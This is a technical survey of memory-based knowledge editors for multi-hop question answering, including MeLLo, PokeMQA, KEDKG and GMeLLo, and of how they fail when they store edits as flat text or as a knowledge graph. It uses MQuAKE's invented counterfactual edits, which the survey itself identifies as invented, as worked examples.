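# Storing knowledge edits as a graph to answer multi-hop questions

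## Why a stored edit is missed when a question depends on it indirectly

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing particular facts in what a large language model outputs, without retraining the model. Language models learn facts from training text, and some of those facts later change, as when a country gets a new head of government or a footballer signs for another club. Retraining for every such change costs too much. Some editing methods alter a small part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Memory-based editors leave the weights unchanged. They keep the new facts in an outside store, the edit memory, search it when a question arrives, and add what they find to the prompt. Shi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-enhanced Knowledge Editing in Language Models for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, cite studies in which models readily used outside facts supplied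 in the prompt, even when those facts contradicted what they had learned in training. Finding the right fact to put in the prompt is harder.

Editors represent a fact as a triple, (subject, relation, object), for instance (Misery, author, Stephen King). An edit replaces only the object of a triple. Many triples together form a knowledge graph, in which the entities are nodes and each relation is a labelled edge from subject to object. The first memory-based editors for complex questions did not use these edges. They stored each edit as a separate sentence, such as "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins", in a flat memory, which has no links between its entries, and searched the sentences by similarity.

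### The Misery example

Shi and colleagues give an example with two invented edits, (Misery, author, Stephen King → Richard Dawkins) and (United Kingdom, capital, London → Birmingham). They ask for the capital of the country where the author of Misery held citizenship. This is a multi-hop question because answering it takes several facts in sequence, and the object of each fact is the subject of the next. This sequence is called the question's fact chain, and the edits change which facts it contains.

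| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Misery, author, Stephen King) | (Misery, author, Richard Dawkins), edited |
| 2 | (Stephen King, citizen of, United States) | (Richard Dawkins, citizen of, United Kingdom), unedited |
| 3 | (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.) | (United Kingdom, capital, Birmingham), edited |

The simplest editor runs a similarity search with the whole question. An embedding model turns the question and each stored sentence into vectors, and the search returns the few sentences whose vectors are nearest to the question's. It should find the Misery edit easily, since the question contains both the book's title and the word "author". The capital edit is harder to find because the question doesn't mention the United Kingdom, London or Birmingham. The question shares only the word "capital" with the edit, and stored sentences about other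 countries' capitals contain that word too. The search would still return the edit from a memory of two edits, but in a memory of thousands, other sentences about capitals, authors and citizenship could rank above it. Shi and colleagues attribute the edit's low similarity score to this mismatch of entities.

Richard Dawkins and the United Kingdom are bridge entities, which are part of the fact chain but are not named in the question. If the search returns only the Misery edit, the model can use its own knowledge to get from Dawkins to the United Kingdom, and will then answer London. A wrong answer to a question that depends on an edit only through a bridge entity is an indirect-dependence failure. It is easy to overlook because the model did use one of the new facts.

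A better embedding model would not be enough to fix this, because whether the capital edit matters to the question depends on the Misery edit. If Stephen King is still the author, the chain runs through the United States, and the capital of the United Kingdom doesn't affect the answer. The editor can't tell whether the capital edit is relevant just by comparing it with the question. It has to work out at least part of the chain first.

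### The MQuAKE benchmark

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark used to evaluate the later editors. Earlier tests mainly checked whether an edited model could repeat the new fact. MQuAKE tests the fact's consequences. For example, if Rishi Sunak becomes the British prime minister, the answer to who is married to the prime minister should change as well.

Each case in the benchmark starts from a chain of two to four true facts, $(s_1, r_1, o_1), \dots, (s_n, r_n, o_n)$. Each fact's object is the next fact's subject ($o_i = s_{i+1}$), and the last object $o_n$ is the answer. An edit replaces $o_i$ with a new object $o_i^*$. The chain then follows the true facts about the new object, unless another edit changes them, and ends in a new answer $o_n^*$.

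The edits in the counterfactual part are deliberately false, like those in the Misery example, so a model cannot already know them from training. The commonly used version, MQuAKE-CF-3K, has 1,000 cases each of two, three and four hops. Each case has one to four edits, and there are 2,786 different edits in total. The temporal part, MQuAKE-T, uses facts that really changed in recent years. It has 1,868 cases, most of them two hops long, with one edit each. These cases share only 96 different edits, so MQuAKE-T is a much easier test of search, even when all the edits are in memory at once.

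Each case has one question phrased three ways, and the usual scoring counts the case as correct if an editor gets any of the three right. This is generous, because an editor that fails on two of the three phrasings still gets full credit. The reference answers also contain errors, which are the subject of *MQuAKE-Remastered* by Zhong, Lu and colleagues.

Researchers also vary the edit batch size, the number of test cases whose edits are in memory at once. With a batch size of one, the memory holds only the edits for the current question, so there is little they could be confused with during the search. The larger settings are usually 100 cases and the whole dataset.

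Two measures of success recur throughout this literature. Multi-hop accuracy (M-Acc) is the share of multi-hop questions whose final answer is correct. *PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy (H-Acc), which also requires every intermediate answer to match the edited chain of facts. For the Misery question, M-Acc requires only the final answer, "Birmingham", while H-Acc also requires the intermediate answers "Richard Dawkins" and then "the United Kingdom". H-Acc can be measured only for editors that write out their intermediate answers.

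In MQuAKE's best-known result, GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021, answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly before any editing. After the edits were inserted with ROME, which rewrites the weights of one layer, it answered 7.6%. (The corrected version of September 2024 gives 40.5% and 7.4% on a repaired subset.) This 2023 result did much to turn attention to editors that store the facts outside the model. Weight editors have improved somewhat since then. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same edit into several layers gained 15.5 points on two-hop questions, though it also altered some facts that should have stayed the same.

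### MeLLo: one hop at a time

*MQuAKE* also proposed such an editor, MeLLo. It has a flat memory, and it avoids searching with the whole question. A prompt with a few worked examples leads the language model through a loop:

1. The model writes the next sub-question.
2. It gives a tentative answer from its own, unedited knowledge.
3. A retriever looks up the stored edit most similar to the sub-question.
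4. The model compares the edit with the tentative answer. If they contradict each other, the edit's object becomes the answer to this step. Otherwise the tentative answer stands.

The loop repeats with the new intermediate answer until the model writes a final answer. Step 4 is MeLLo's gate, the rule that determines whether each intermediate answer comes from the edit memory or the unedited model.

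If every step succeeds, the Misery question takes three rounds. In the first, the model generates the sub-question "Who wrote Misery?" and tentatively answers Stephen King. The retriever returns the Misery edit, which contradicts that answer, so the model changes it to Richard Dawkins. In the second, the model generates a sub-question about Dawkins's country of citizenship and answers the United Kingdom. No edit concerns his citizenship, but the retriever still returns the nearest sentence, which the model has to identify as irrelevant. The third sub-question is about the capital of the United Kingdom. Because the query now names the bridge entity, the retriever can find the relevant edit, and the model changes its answer from London to Birmingham.

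Searching with one sub-question at a time improves on searching with the whole question because each answer supplies the entity that the next search needs, but it also makes each round depend on the earlier ones. If the model misses the Misery edit, it continues with the United States and Washington, D.C., and never generates the sub-question that would have retrieved the capital edit. The retriever itself can also fail. Across *MQuAKE*'s test settings, the share of cases for which MeLLo retrieved every necessary edit fell from 88.1% to 59.7%.

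Gu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the prompt. A single prompt has to teach the model to split questions, answer them and detect contradictions. They argue that a handful of examples is not enough to teach the contradiction check, and that the instructions for it interfere with splitting the question. In one of their examples, the question asks for the head of state of the country that the band Buckcherry comes from. The model first asks for the country and correctly answers the United States. The retriever returns a sentence naming Joe Biden as the American head of state. The model correctly finds no contradiction, but then gives Joe Biden as the answer to the question about the country. It has skipped a hop, although its final answer is still correct.

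Such shortcuts can account for nearly all of a score. On the temporal part of MQuAKE, with one case in memory, MeLLo running on the small open model LLaMa-2-7B reached an M-Acc of 97.7% but an H-Acc of 0.21%. The memory held only one edit to retrieve, and in a case like Buckcherry's the object of that edit is already the answer to the whole question. The stronger GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a lower M-Acc in the same setting, 88.12%, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that the weaker model was not reaching those answers by reasoning.

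### PokeMQA: a separate check

PokeMQA, the editor that Gu and colleagues built in response, keeps the loop of sub-questions and the flat memory of sentences, but uses a separate scope detector instead of the language model to decide whether a stored edit applies. The detector estimates whether the sub-question falls within the scope of a stored edit, so the model doesn't need to produce a tentative answer for comparison. An edit's scope is the set of single-hop questions that ask for exactly that fact in different words. For example, "What is the country of origin of hockey?" and "Where did hockey originate?" belong to the same scope. If the detector finds a match, the edit is added to the prompt and the model takes its answer from there. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge.

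The detector consists of two small text classifiers. The first encodes the sub-question and each edit separately, which is fast, and discards every edit with a probability below 0.5. If one edit remains, the detector returns it. If several remain, the second classifier processes each one together with the sub-question, which is slower but more accurate, and picks the most probable edit if its probability is at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues trained both classifiers on edits paired with rephrased questions and excluded test edits from the training data. To choose between trained versions, they measured how often the correct edit scored highest for its question and how often every unrelated edit stayed below the threshold. Using ordinary classification accuracy had led them to stop training too early.

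PokeMQA also helps the model with its first sub-question, when there is no earlier answer to use. An entity linker finds the question's main entity in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and PokeMQA adds a short description of it to the prompt, such as "Messi, a human". PokeMQA uses the graph only for this description and stores the edits as unconnected sentences.

The table gives the scores that Gu and colleagues report for both editors on MQuAKE-CF-3K, in per cent, with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as the language model.

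| Cases in memory | MeLLo, M-Acc | MeLLo, H-Acc | PokeMQA, M-Acc | PokeMQA, H-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.43 | 28.80 | 67.27 | 56.37 |
| 100 | 40.87 | 28.13 | 56.00 | 49.63 |
| 3,000 | 35.27 | 25.30 | 45.87 | 39.77 |

MeLLo's M-Acc drops by 22 points as the memory fills, while its H-Acc drops by less than four. Most of the answers it loses seem to be right ones that it had reached by a wrong path. PokeMQA starts with far more correct paths, and its H-Acc falls by nearly 17 points. An experiment without the slower classifier suggests that crowding is part of the cause. Removing that classifier changed H-Acc by 0.3 points with one case in memory but lowered it by almost six with all 3,000, presumably because the fast classifier alone lets through too many edits that merely resemble the right one.

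### Edit skipping, and the case for linked triples

Both editors also depend on the model generating the right sub-question, and no detector can repair a bad one. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error edit skipping. It can happen when a sub-question is coarser than the edit. Asked where the First Lady of the United States was born, a model may begin with "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" when the stored edit concerns who is president. That sub-question leaves out the president, who is the bridge entity. A sub-question can also be finer than the edit. In one of the paper's test cases, the memory held the edit that Los Angeles is in the continent of Asia, but PokeMQA generated a sub-question about which *state* Los Angeles is in. The edit did not match, so the model answered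 from its old knowledge and the final answer was wrong.

The same could happen in the Misery example. After reaching Richard Dawkins, a model may ask directly for the capital of his country. This question is sensible but doesn't name the United Kingdom, so the edit to its capital is missed for the same reason, one hop later. PokeMQA's scope detector would be right by its own definition to report no match, because the scope of the capital edit contains only questions that ask for the capital of the United Kingdom. Simon and Ewetz make the related complaint that splitting questions in this way leads existing editors into illogical chains of reasoning. Their editor, CHECK, analyses a chain before executing it, much as a compiler checks a program before it runs.

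The problem persisted with GPT-4o-mini, a newer but small model. Liu and colleagues used it to run MeLLo and PokeMQA on 2,002 MQuAKE cases whose edits do not conflict with each other. With all the edits in memory, MeLLo had an M-Acc of 17.20% and PokeMQA 34.73%.

Their own method, IRAKE, reached 46.75% with a flat memory. Before splitting the question, it fetches the three edits most similar to it and has the language model choose the one that would help. It then shows the model the single-hop question belonging to that edit as a guide for its next sub-question. After each hop, the model rewrites the main question to include what it has found so far. In a test with LLaMa-3-8B, leaving out this guidance lowered M-Acc from 55.24% to 42.10%. The guide can also mislead the model. For example, an edit about the author of Danse Russe prompted a sub-question about who wrote Danse Macabre, when the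 edit that mattered was about the country where Danse Macabre was created. IRAKE therefore keeps an unguided alternative to return to if no edit turns up. Fitting the sub-questions to the edits thus solves part of the problem without a graph, but each hop still begins with a similarity search over the entire memory.

Linking the triples seemed to avoid that search. Shi and colleagues start from the defining property of a fact chain, which is that the object of one fact is the subject of the next. If the memory stores facts as a graph, an editor only has to consider the edges that leave the node it has reached. From Misery it follows "author" to Richard Dawkins, then "citizen of" to the United Kingdom, then "capital" to Birmingham. It can find the capital edit without relying on the edit's resemblance to the question. A thousand more edits about the capitals of other countries would make the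 right edit harder to find in a flat memory, but they would add no edges to the node for the United Kingdom.

For this to work, the editor has to link "Misery" in the question to the node for the novel (entity linking) and pick the edge that the question asks about at each node (relation matching). The graph must also contain every edge in the chain. A graph made of the two edits alone has an edge from Misery to Richard Dawkins and an edge from the United Kingdom to Birmingham, but no edge from Dawkins to the United Kingdom. His citizenship never changed, so no edit contains it.

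## Turning an edit into a graph entry: triple extraction and entity linking

An editor can follow the edge from Misery to Richard Dawkins only if it has stored that edge correctly. New facts usually arrive as sentences, so an editor that keeps them in a graph has to turn each sentence into a triple (triple extraction) and then match the names in the triple to nodes (entity linking). A flat memory skips both steps. In a graph, a mistake in either step can lose or distort an edit before anyone asks a question about it.

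### How KEDKG stores an edit

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, propose KEDKG, an editor that builds its graph from edit sentences automatically:

1. A relation extraction model, REBEL, reads the sentence and writes one or more triples.
2. An entity linker matches each name in the triples to an entry in Wikidata.
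3. KEDKG stores the entry's ID and its aliases as a node and adds the edge, replacing any earlier edit with the same subject and relation.

The first step turns the sentence "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" into two triples, (Misery, author, Richard Dawkins) and (Richard Dawkins, notable work, Misery).

Huguet Cabot and Navigli (2021), in *REBEL*, treat extraction as a kind of translation. They fine-tuned BART-large, a model that reads one text and writes another, to turn a sentence into a string of triples. In this string, one marker introduces the subject, another the object and a third the relation. The subjects follow the order in which they appear in the sentence, so Misery comes before Dawkins. For a sentence $x$ and an output string $y$, the model assigns the probability

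$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x),$$

where $y_i$ is the next piece of text and $y_{<i}$ is everything written so far. The model generates whatever is likely given its training, and no separate step checks that the sentence supports the result.

The model's training data explain some of its output. Huguet Cabot and Navigli took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, identified entities by their hyperlinks, and looked up every relation that Wikidata records between them. Because two entities can share a sentence that doesn't state their relation, they used a second model to estimate whether the text implied each triple, and kept those that scored above 0.75. They acknowledge that some noise remains. *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (2023) compared the dataset's annotations with triples annotated by hand and found both missing and extra facts. Since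 Wikidata has "author" edges from books to writers and "notable work" edges from writers to books, a model trained this way would plausibly generate both for the Misery sentence.

REBEL's output contains names as they appear in the text, and different names can refer to the same thing. Lu and colleagues give the example of "United States" and "U.S.", which should lead to a single node. They identify their linking tool only as "spacy entity linker", which is probably the add-on package for spaCy, a widely used language-processing library. According to its PyPI page, *Linked Entity Pipeline for spaCy*, the package compares phrases in the text with Wikidata's aliases. If several entities share an alias, it picks the most common one and ignores the context. spaCy also has its own linker, but according to spaCy's documentation that one starts with an empty knowledge base, so Lu and colleagues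 would have had to fill it first.

### GMeLLo's fixed list of relations

*LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces GMeLLo, an editor that uses a prompted language model instead of REBEL. The prompt contains a few example sentences with their triples, a list of permitted relations and the new sentence. GMeLLo then updates a graph based on Wikidata, removing any edges with the same subject and relation as the new edge before adding it.

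The list is meant to give edits and questions the same labels. "Dawkins wrote Misery" and "Who is the author of Misery?" express the relation differently, but an editor that reduces both to "author" can match them exactly. If the model writes a relation that isn't on the list, GMeLLo replaces it with the listed relation whose embedding is nearest.

Chen and colleagues built the list from the test questions. They took the first 500 Wikidata properties that link one item to another, had GPT-3.5-Turbo check which of them each question involved, and kept the 50 most frequent. For MQuAKE-T, the same filter left 35. This list suits the benchmark better than any an editor could have in practice, because nobody knows in advance which relations future questions will involve. Huguet Cabot and Navigli chose REBEL's larger vocabulary of 220 relations by frequency in their training data.

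### Errors in the triple

Extraction can add a triple that the sentence doesn't support. In KEDKG's case study, one edit places the creation of association football in Brazil, and another places Brazil in Africa. The graph receives (Association football, country of origin, Brazil) and (Brazil, continent, Africa), but also the unsupported triple (Brazil, sport, Association football).

The extra triple does not follow from either edit, because a country may have no special connection today with a sport that began there. It does no harm in the case study, because Brazil does play football and the question never asks for Brazil's sport. But if an edit moved the origin of ice hockey to Jamaica, the same pattern would produce (Jamaica, sport, ice hockey), and KEDKG would treat this triple as an edit too. The pattern could also delete correct entries. If a later edit moved the origin of basketball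 to Brazil, it could produce (Brazil, sport, basketball), which would replace the football triple even though a country can have many sports.

The extra Misery triple is easier to defend. If Dawkins wrote the novel, it is one of his works, and Lu and colleagues present the triple as something conventional editors often overlook. It could help with a question that starts from Dawkins and asks what he wrote. But no edit makes Misery his *notable* work, so a question about the genre of his notable work should still lead to one of his real books. KEDKG would go to Misery instead and continue from there. A flat memory contains only the original sentence, which PokeMQA's scope detector should reject for this question because the question doesn't ask who wrote Misery.

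The extractor can also reverse a triple. Chen and colleagues report that Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, often turned the Misery sentence into (Richard Dawkins, author, Misery). GMeLLo's update only removes edges that start from the new triple's subject, so the old edge from Misery to Stephen King stays in place, and a query would follow the old chain to Washington, D.C. GMeLLo also keeps the edit sentences in a flat list, from which a language model produces a separate answer. When the two answers disagree, GMeLLo uses the one from the graph, so it would return the old answer even though the correct sentence is still in the list.

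To repair reversed triples, Chen and colleagues use spaCy to check whether the object of an edited triple is a person, and swap subject and object if it isn't. This is only safe for relations whose object should be a person, such as author or head of state. The rule would wrongly reverse (United Kingdom, capital, Birmingham), which is already in the right order but has a city as its object. A current language model would probably reverse far fewer triples than Vicuna-7B, and might not need the rule.

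A closed vocabulary can also force an edit into the wrong relation. GMeLLo's list includes "head of government" but nothing for a deputy prime minister. If an edit named a new deputy, the nearest label might well be "head of government", and the update would then replace the prime minister in the graph. Any chain that passed through that country's head of government would give a wrong answer, even if no edit concerned that office. A search for the nearest embedding always returns a label, and Chen and colleagues don't describe a minimum similarity below which GMeLLo would leave an edit out. A flat memory would keep the word "deputy" in the edit's sentence, and the language model could take it into account.

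### Errors in the nodes

Even a correct triple can end up at the wrong node. Suppose an edit makes Savannah the capital of the US state of Georgia. REBEL might write (Georgia, capital, Savannah), which drops the words "US state" that a plain-sentence version of the edit would have kept. The entity linker that KEDKG probably uses will then attach the edge to the country if that is the more common meaning of "Georgia" in its data. A question about the state's capital may still get the right answer, because the linker makes the same mistake on the question. But a question about the capital of a Georgian chess player's country will now also lead to Savannah.

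Linkers that use context can avoid this error, but they may link the same name differently in different sentences. Misery is both a novel and a film. If the linker attaches the edit to the film and later links the question to the novel, the graph lookup will find no edited author for the novel. The unedited model then answers Stephen King. A similarity search over sentences would still find the edit.

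One entity can also end up as two nodes. Suppose one edit makes Dawkins a citizen of "Britain" and another changes the capital of "the United Kingdom". A linker might match "Britain" to the island of Great Britain, which has a separate entry in Wikidata. GMeLLo's query moves from node to node, so it would reach the island and find no capital there. KEDKG instead writes the name of each answer into the next sub-question and links it again, but it would fail at the same point if the linker matched "Britain" to the island again. A flat memory has a fair chance of finding the capital edit from the word "Britain", since an embedding model is likely to place the two names close together.

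Such near misses are a known weakness of linkers built on language models. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) examined the mistakes of one such system, DeepEL. Excluding cases where the reference answer was wrong, the errors were split about equally between choosing an entity that was too broad, choosing one that was too narrow, and giving no answer when the right candidate was available. These errors tended to occur when the model had produced an overly detailed explanation of the entity, which then influenced its choice.

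Aliases link different names for the same entity, but only the names on the list. In KEDKG's football example, the language model answers the first sub-question with "Association Football (Soccer)", while the node's name is "Association football". KEDKG still found the edge, but it would probably have failed with a nickname that Wikidata doesn't record or a company's recently adopted name. When KEDKG can't find a subject in its graph, it uses the unedited model's answer. A missed alias therefore produces the old answer without any warning. An embedding model can often match a name that is missing from the list, especially if the rest of the sentence is similar.

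Some entities have no entry to link to. If a little-known engineer becomes chief executive of Boeing, the news may arrive before she has a Wikidata entry. The linker may then return nothing, which leaves the edge's object without an ID. If her name is common, the linker may instead return a namesake. The name in the graph will look right, but a multi-hop query will continue with the namesake's birthplace and nationality. An edit stored as a plain sentence can use her name without an ID.

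The package that KEDKG probably uses makes this problem worse because it works from a fixed copy of Wikidata. Its developers removed several large categories from that copy, including train stations and villages in China. If an edit changed a person's birthplace to one of these villages, the package would find no match, even if Wikidata had listed the village for years. Lu and colleagues don't describe what KEDKG does when there is no match. The editor could add its own node to the graph and link it to Wikidata later, but it would then have to recognise the new entry when it appeared. Some linkers make this easier. Mealey, Karr and colleagues (2025) note in *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* that the linker ReFinED accepts new entities in its catalogue without retraining.

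### How often extraction and linking fail

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measures linking error separately. KEDKG's ablations replace the two classifiers that work on the question and remove the step that handles conflicting edits, but leave REBEL and the linker unchanged. Chen and colleagues come a little closer to measuring linking error, reporting that the graph half of GMeLLo answered 43.3% of MQuAKE-CF-3K cases correctly with GPT-J and 35.9% with Vicuna. They attribute the gap mainly to reversed triples and wrongly chosen relations. These errors include mistakes in reading the questions as well as the edits.

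KEDKG's overall scores give a rough upper limit on the share of edits it failed to store correctly. With one case in memory and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as the language model, it had an H-Acc of 65.33% on MQuAKE-CF-3K. An edit that never became a usable entry would almost always make its chain wrong, so storage errors can have affected at most about 35% of cases. The cases have two edits on average, so if the errors were independent, KEDKG would have lost or damaged no more than about one edit in five. The true share could be much lower, since poor sub-questions and gaps in the language model's knowledge also cause failures.

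This is better than one would expect from the linker's documentation. Its PyPI page gives an accuracy of around 70% for always choosing the most common entity, measured on Wikipedia links, and describes the package as experimental and unsuitable for production. KEDKG could not have scored so well if the linker had failed on 30% of subjects and every failure had lost an edit. The names in MQuAKE may be easier to link than those in Wikipedia, and the system can still find an edit if the linker makes the same mistake on both the edit and the question.

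Performance is much worse on text that differs from the tools' training data. Mealey and colleagues tested 16 tools on American aviation incident reports, which contain abbreviations, missing subjects and text entirely in capitals. Of the four linkers, the one they list as spaCy's EntityLinker had the best overall score, but only 15% of the links it proposed were correct, and it found 30% of the links in the hand-made reference set. BLINK proposed fewer links, of which 57% were correct, but it found only 8% of those in the reference set. REBEL produced 181 triples from 100 reports, and a domain expert judged 30% of them to be semantically accurate. In three cases it included an entity that the report didn't mention.

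In its published results, by contrast, REBEL reached an F1 score of 91.76 after fine-tuning on sentences from the New York Times. F1 combines the share of proposed triples that are correct with the share of correct triples that the model finds. News about politicians and footballers is more like these sentences than like a maintenance report, so the aviation results probably understate how well extraction would work for most of the edits that MQuAKE imitates. The aviation results are more relevant to a company that wants to keep a model up to date from its own records.

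Newer extractors built on language models make the same kinds of mistake. *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (2025) sorted the errors of one such pipeline on the REBEL dataset. Of these errors, 73% combined missing and invented relations, 11% were invented relations alone, 9% were missing relations alone, and 7% were mismatches. The mismatches included swapped subjects and objects, and the pipeline sometimes used a vague label such as "is" instead of the actual relation. These percentages don't show how often the pipeline failed. Flaws in the dataset's annotations also make the count uncertain, although the evaluation did not penalise valid relations that the annotators had missed.

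*Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) has the most recent measurements for rare and new entities. It uses a benchmark in five Asian languages in which each text comes with an image and the name to be linked is already marked. The best earlier system, Cultural Pangea, linked 81.1% of names correctly. On the rarest 5% of entities, its accuracy was 15.4 to 39.9 points lower, depending on which of 15 measures of rarity was used. The drop was smallest for entities with the newest entries, where accuracy was about 66%. For entities with the fewest statements in Wikidata, accuracy fell 37 points to about 44%. An entity that has just entered the news is likely to have both a new entry and few statements.

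Better linkers recover part of this loss. Pengpun and colleagues let an eight-billion-parameter model search Wikipedia repeatedly and reason about the results before it chose an entry. The model reached 87.9% overall and improved on Cultural Pangea by up to 23.3 points on the rare groups. Among the entities with articles in the fewest languages, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 63.9%, but more than a third of the links were still wrong. The test used images and multiple languages, so these figures are hard to apply to short English edits. Every entity in the test also had a Wikipedia page, so the results don't cover people and organisations that have no entry.

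MQuAKE has almost none of these difficulties. A typical edit sentence is "The chief executive officer of Boeing is Marc Benioff", which states a single fact and gives both names in full. A news report might instead say that "the planemaker's board has picked her to take over in March", and the reader would have to find the company and the person in earlier paragraphs. The replacement objects in MQuAKE also come from Wikidata, so none is too new to have an entry.

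The benchmark also supplies every edit as a finished triple. An editor that loads these triples directly starts with a perfect record of the edits, so its score doesn't reflect any extraction or linking errors. KEDKG starts from the sentences instead. Running it again from the benchmark's triples would show how much accuracy it loses by converting sentences to triples, but Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

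## Which facts the graph must hold

Even a perfect record of the edits often contains only part of a fact chain. The Misery chain, for example, also needs Richard Dawkins's citizenship, which nobody edited. Chen and colleagues report that the 3,000 chains in MQuAKE-CF-3K contain 9,000 facts, of which 6,015 are edits. Edits supply every fact in 1,065 of the chains, while the other 1,935 need at least one unedited fact. In MQuAKE-T, where each case has a single edit, more than half of the facts are unedited.

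An editor can take unedited facts from the language model or from a larger graph. KEDKG's graph holds only edits, so the language model answers the other hops. GMeLLo and RAE (Shi et al.) instead merge the edits into Wikidata, so one path can include both edited and unedited facts. RAE uses a language model's probabilities to search the merged graph, while GMeLLo uses a formal query.

### Merging edits into a base graph

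Let $G$ be the base graph, and let an edit change $(h, r, t)$ to $(h, r, t')$, where $h$ is the subject, $r$ the relation, $t$ the old object and $t'$ the new one. Shi and colleagues define the merged graph $G^*$ as

$$
G^* = \begin{cases} \big(G \setminus \{(h,r,t)\}\big) \cup \{(h,r,t')\} & \text{if } (h,r,t) \in G, \\ G \cup \{(h,r,t')\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The merge replaces the old triple with the new one if the old triple is in the graph, and otherwise adds the new one. Wikidata has an edge from Misery to Stephen King, so the first edit replaces that edge with one to Richard Dawkins.

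The rule deletes an old triple only if its object matches the one in the edit, so it fails when the base graph has a different object. Suppose the base graph dates from Liz Truss's seven weeks as British prime minister, and an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak. The graph has no triple for Johnson to delete, so the merge adds Sunak, leaves Truss in place, and gives the United Kingdom two heads of government. GMeLLo avoids this by deleting every edge with the edit's subject and relation, whatever the object. But if an edit corrects the name of one of a writer's three children, GMeLLo removes all three and adds back only the corrected one.

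### The Misery question in both designs

When nothing goes wrong, both designs reach Birmingham.

| Hop | Graph of edits alone | Edits merged into Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Author of Misery | edited edge to Richard Dawkins | edited edge to Richard Dawkins |
| His citizenship | no edge; the model recalls the United Kingdom | Wikidata's edge to the United Kingdom |
| Capital of that country | edited edge to Birmingham | edited edge to Birmingham |

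A graph that holds only edits relies on the model's memory for the second hop. Dawkins was born in Nairobi, and a model that confused birthplace with citizenship might answer Kenya. No edit concerns Kenya's capital, so the model would also answer the last hop from memory, giving Nairobi. The edit to the British capital would go unused. Nothing would alert the editor to the mistake, because the graph has no record of Dawkins's citizenship to compare with the model's answer.

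If Wikidata lacks the citizenship fact, the merged graph still has a node for Dawkins, perhaps with edges for his birthplace and employer, but a query for his citizenship finds nothing. The editor can at least detect this failure. GMeLLo then abandons the path and uses a separate answer, which the language model bases on edits retrieved by their similarity to the whole question. In a large memory, this flat search tends to miss the capital edit, so the answer could well be London. A gap in the graph thus brings back the indirect-dependence failure. An editor that used the model only to supply the missing citizenship could have returned to the graph at the United Kingdom and found Birmingham.

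### How GMeLLo answers a question

GMeLLo produces two answers to each question and then chooses between them:

1. A language model rewrites the question as a relation chain, which consists of the entity named in the question, a series of relations from the permitted list, and a variable for each unknown entity. The prompt for MQuAKE-CF contains four worked examples.
2. GMeLLo puts the chain into a template for SPARQL, a query language for graphs such as Wikidata, and searches the merged graph.
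3. Separately, an embedding model called Contriever retrieves the edit sentences most similar to the whole question, and the language model answers with these sentences in its prompt.
4. If the query returns an entity, GMeLLo gives that entity's name as the final answer. Otherwise it gives the language model's answer.

In simplified form, the query for the Misery question is:

```
SELECT ?z WHERE {
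  Misery  author                  ?x .
  ?x      country_of_citizenship  ?y .
  ?y      capital                 ?z .
}
LIMIT 1
```

The query returns a result only if the graph contains all three edges. The last line limits the result to one entity even if several fit. If the author had two citizenships, the answer could be the capital of either country.

Chen and colleagues combine the graph with a language model because the graph answers a limited range of questions precisely, while the language model can attempt any question. For MQuAKE-CF, they put six retrieved edits in the prompt when the memory held more than one case. In a trial with Vicuna, average accuracy fell from 10.8% with six edits to 5.5% with a hundred.

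### Results by edit batch size

The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE-CF-3K in per cent. "Model only" uses the language model's answer from the retrieved edits, and "graph only" uses the answer the query returns.

| Language model | Cases in memory | MeLLo | Model only | Graph only | GMeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1 | 20.3 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 12.5 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
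| GPT-J | 1,000 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 43.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-J | 3,000 | 9.8 | 12.2 | 43.3 | 49.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 20.3 | 72.6 | 35.9 | 71.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 11.9 | 27.0 | 35.9 | 46.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1,000 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 35.9 | 42.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3,000 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 35.9 | 41.9 |

With one case in memory, the model receives exactly the edits it needs and outperforms the graph. When memory holds all 3,000 cases, the similarity search rarely finds those edits, and the graph provides most of GMeLLo's correct answers. PokeMQA, which splits the question into hops before it searches, loses less accuracy as cases are added than the model-only half of GMeLLo. With Vicuna, it scored 45.8% with one case and 31.6% with all 3,000.

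GMeLLo's lead over PokeMQA is smaller with a stronger model. With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the full memory, GMeLLo reached 51.4% accuracy, compared with 45.87% reported in PokeMQA's own paper. With GPT-3.5-turbo, GMeLLo reached 66.4%. GMeLLo is also less accurate on longer chains. With GPT-J and one case in memory, it answered 89.5% of two-hop questions correctly, but only 65.6% of four-hop ones.

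Chen and colleagues also counted disagreements between the graph's answers and the model's, this time over all 9,000 phrasings. With GPT-J and one case in memory, the graph corrected a wrong answer on 8.1% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 12.5%, so overriding the model did more harm than good on individual questions. GMeLLo's score still rose above the model's, probably because a case counts as correct if any of its three phrasings gets the right answer. With the full memory, the graph corrected 25.0% of the answers and made only 0.7% wrong, since few of the model's answers were still right.

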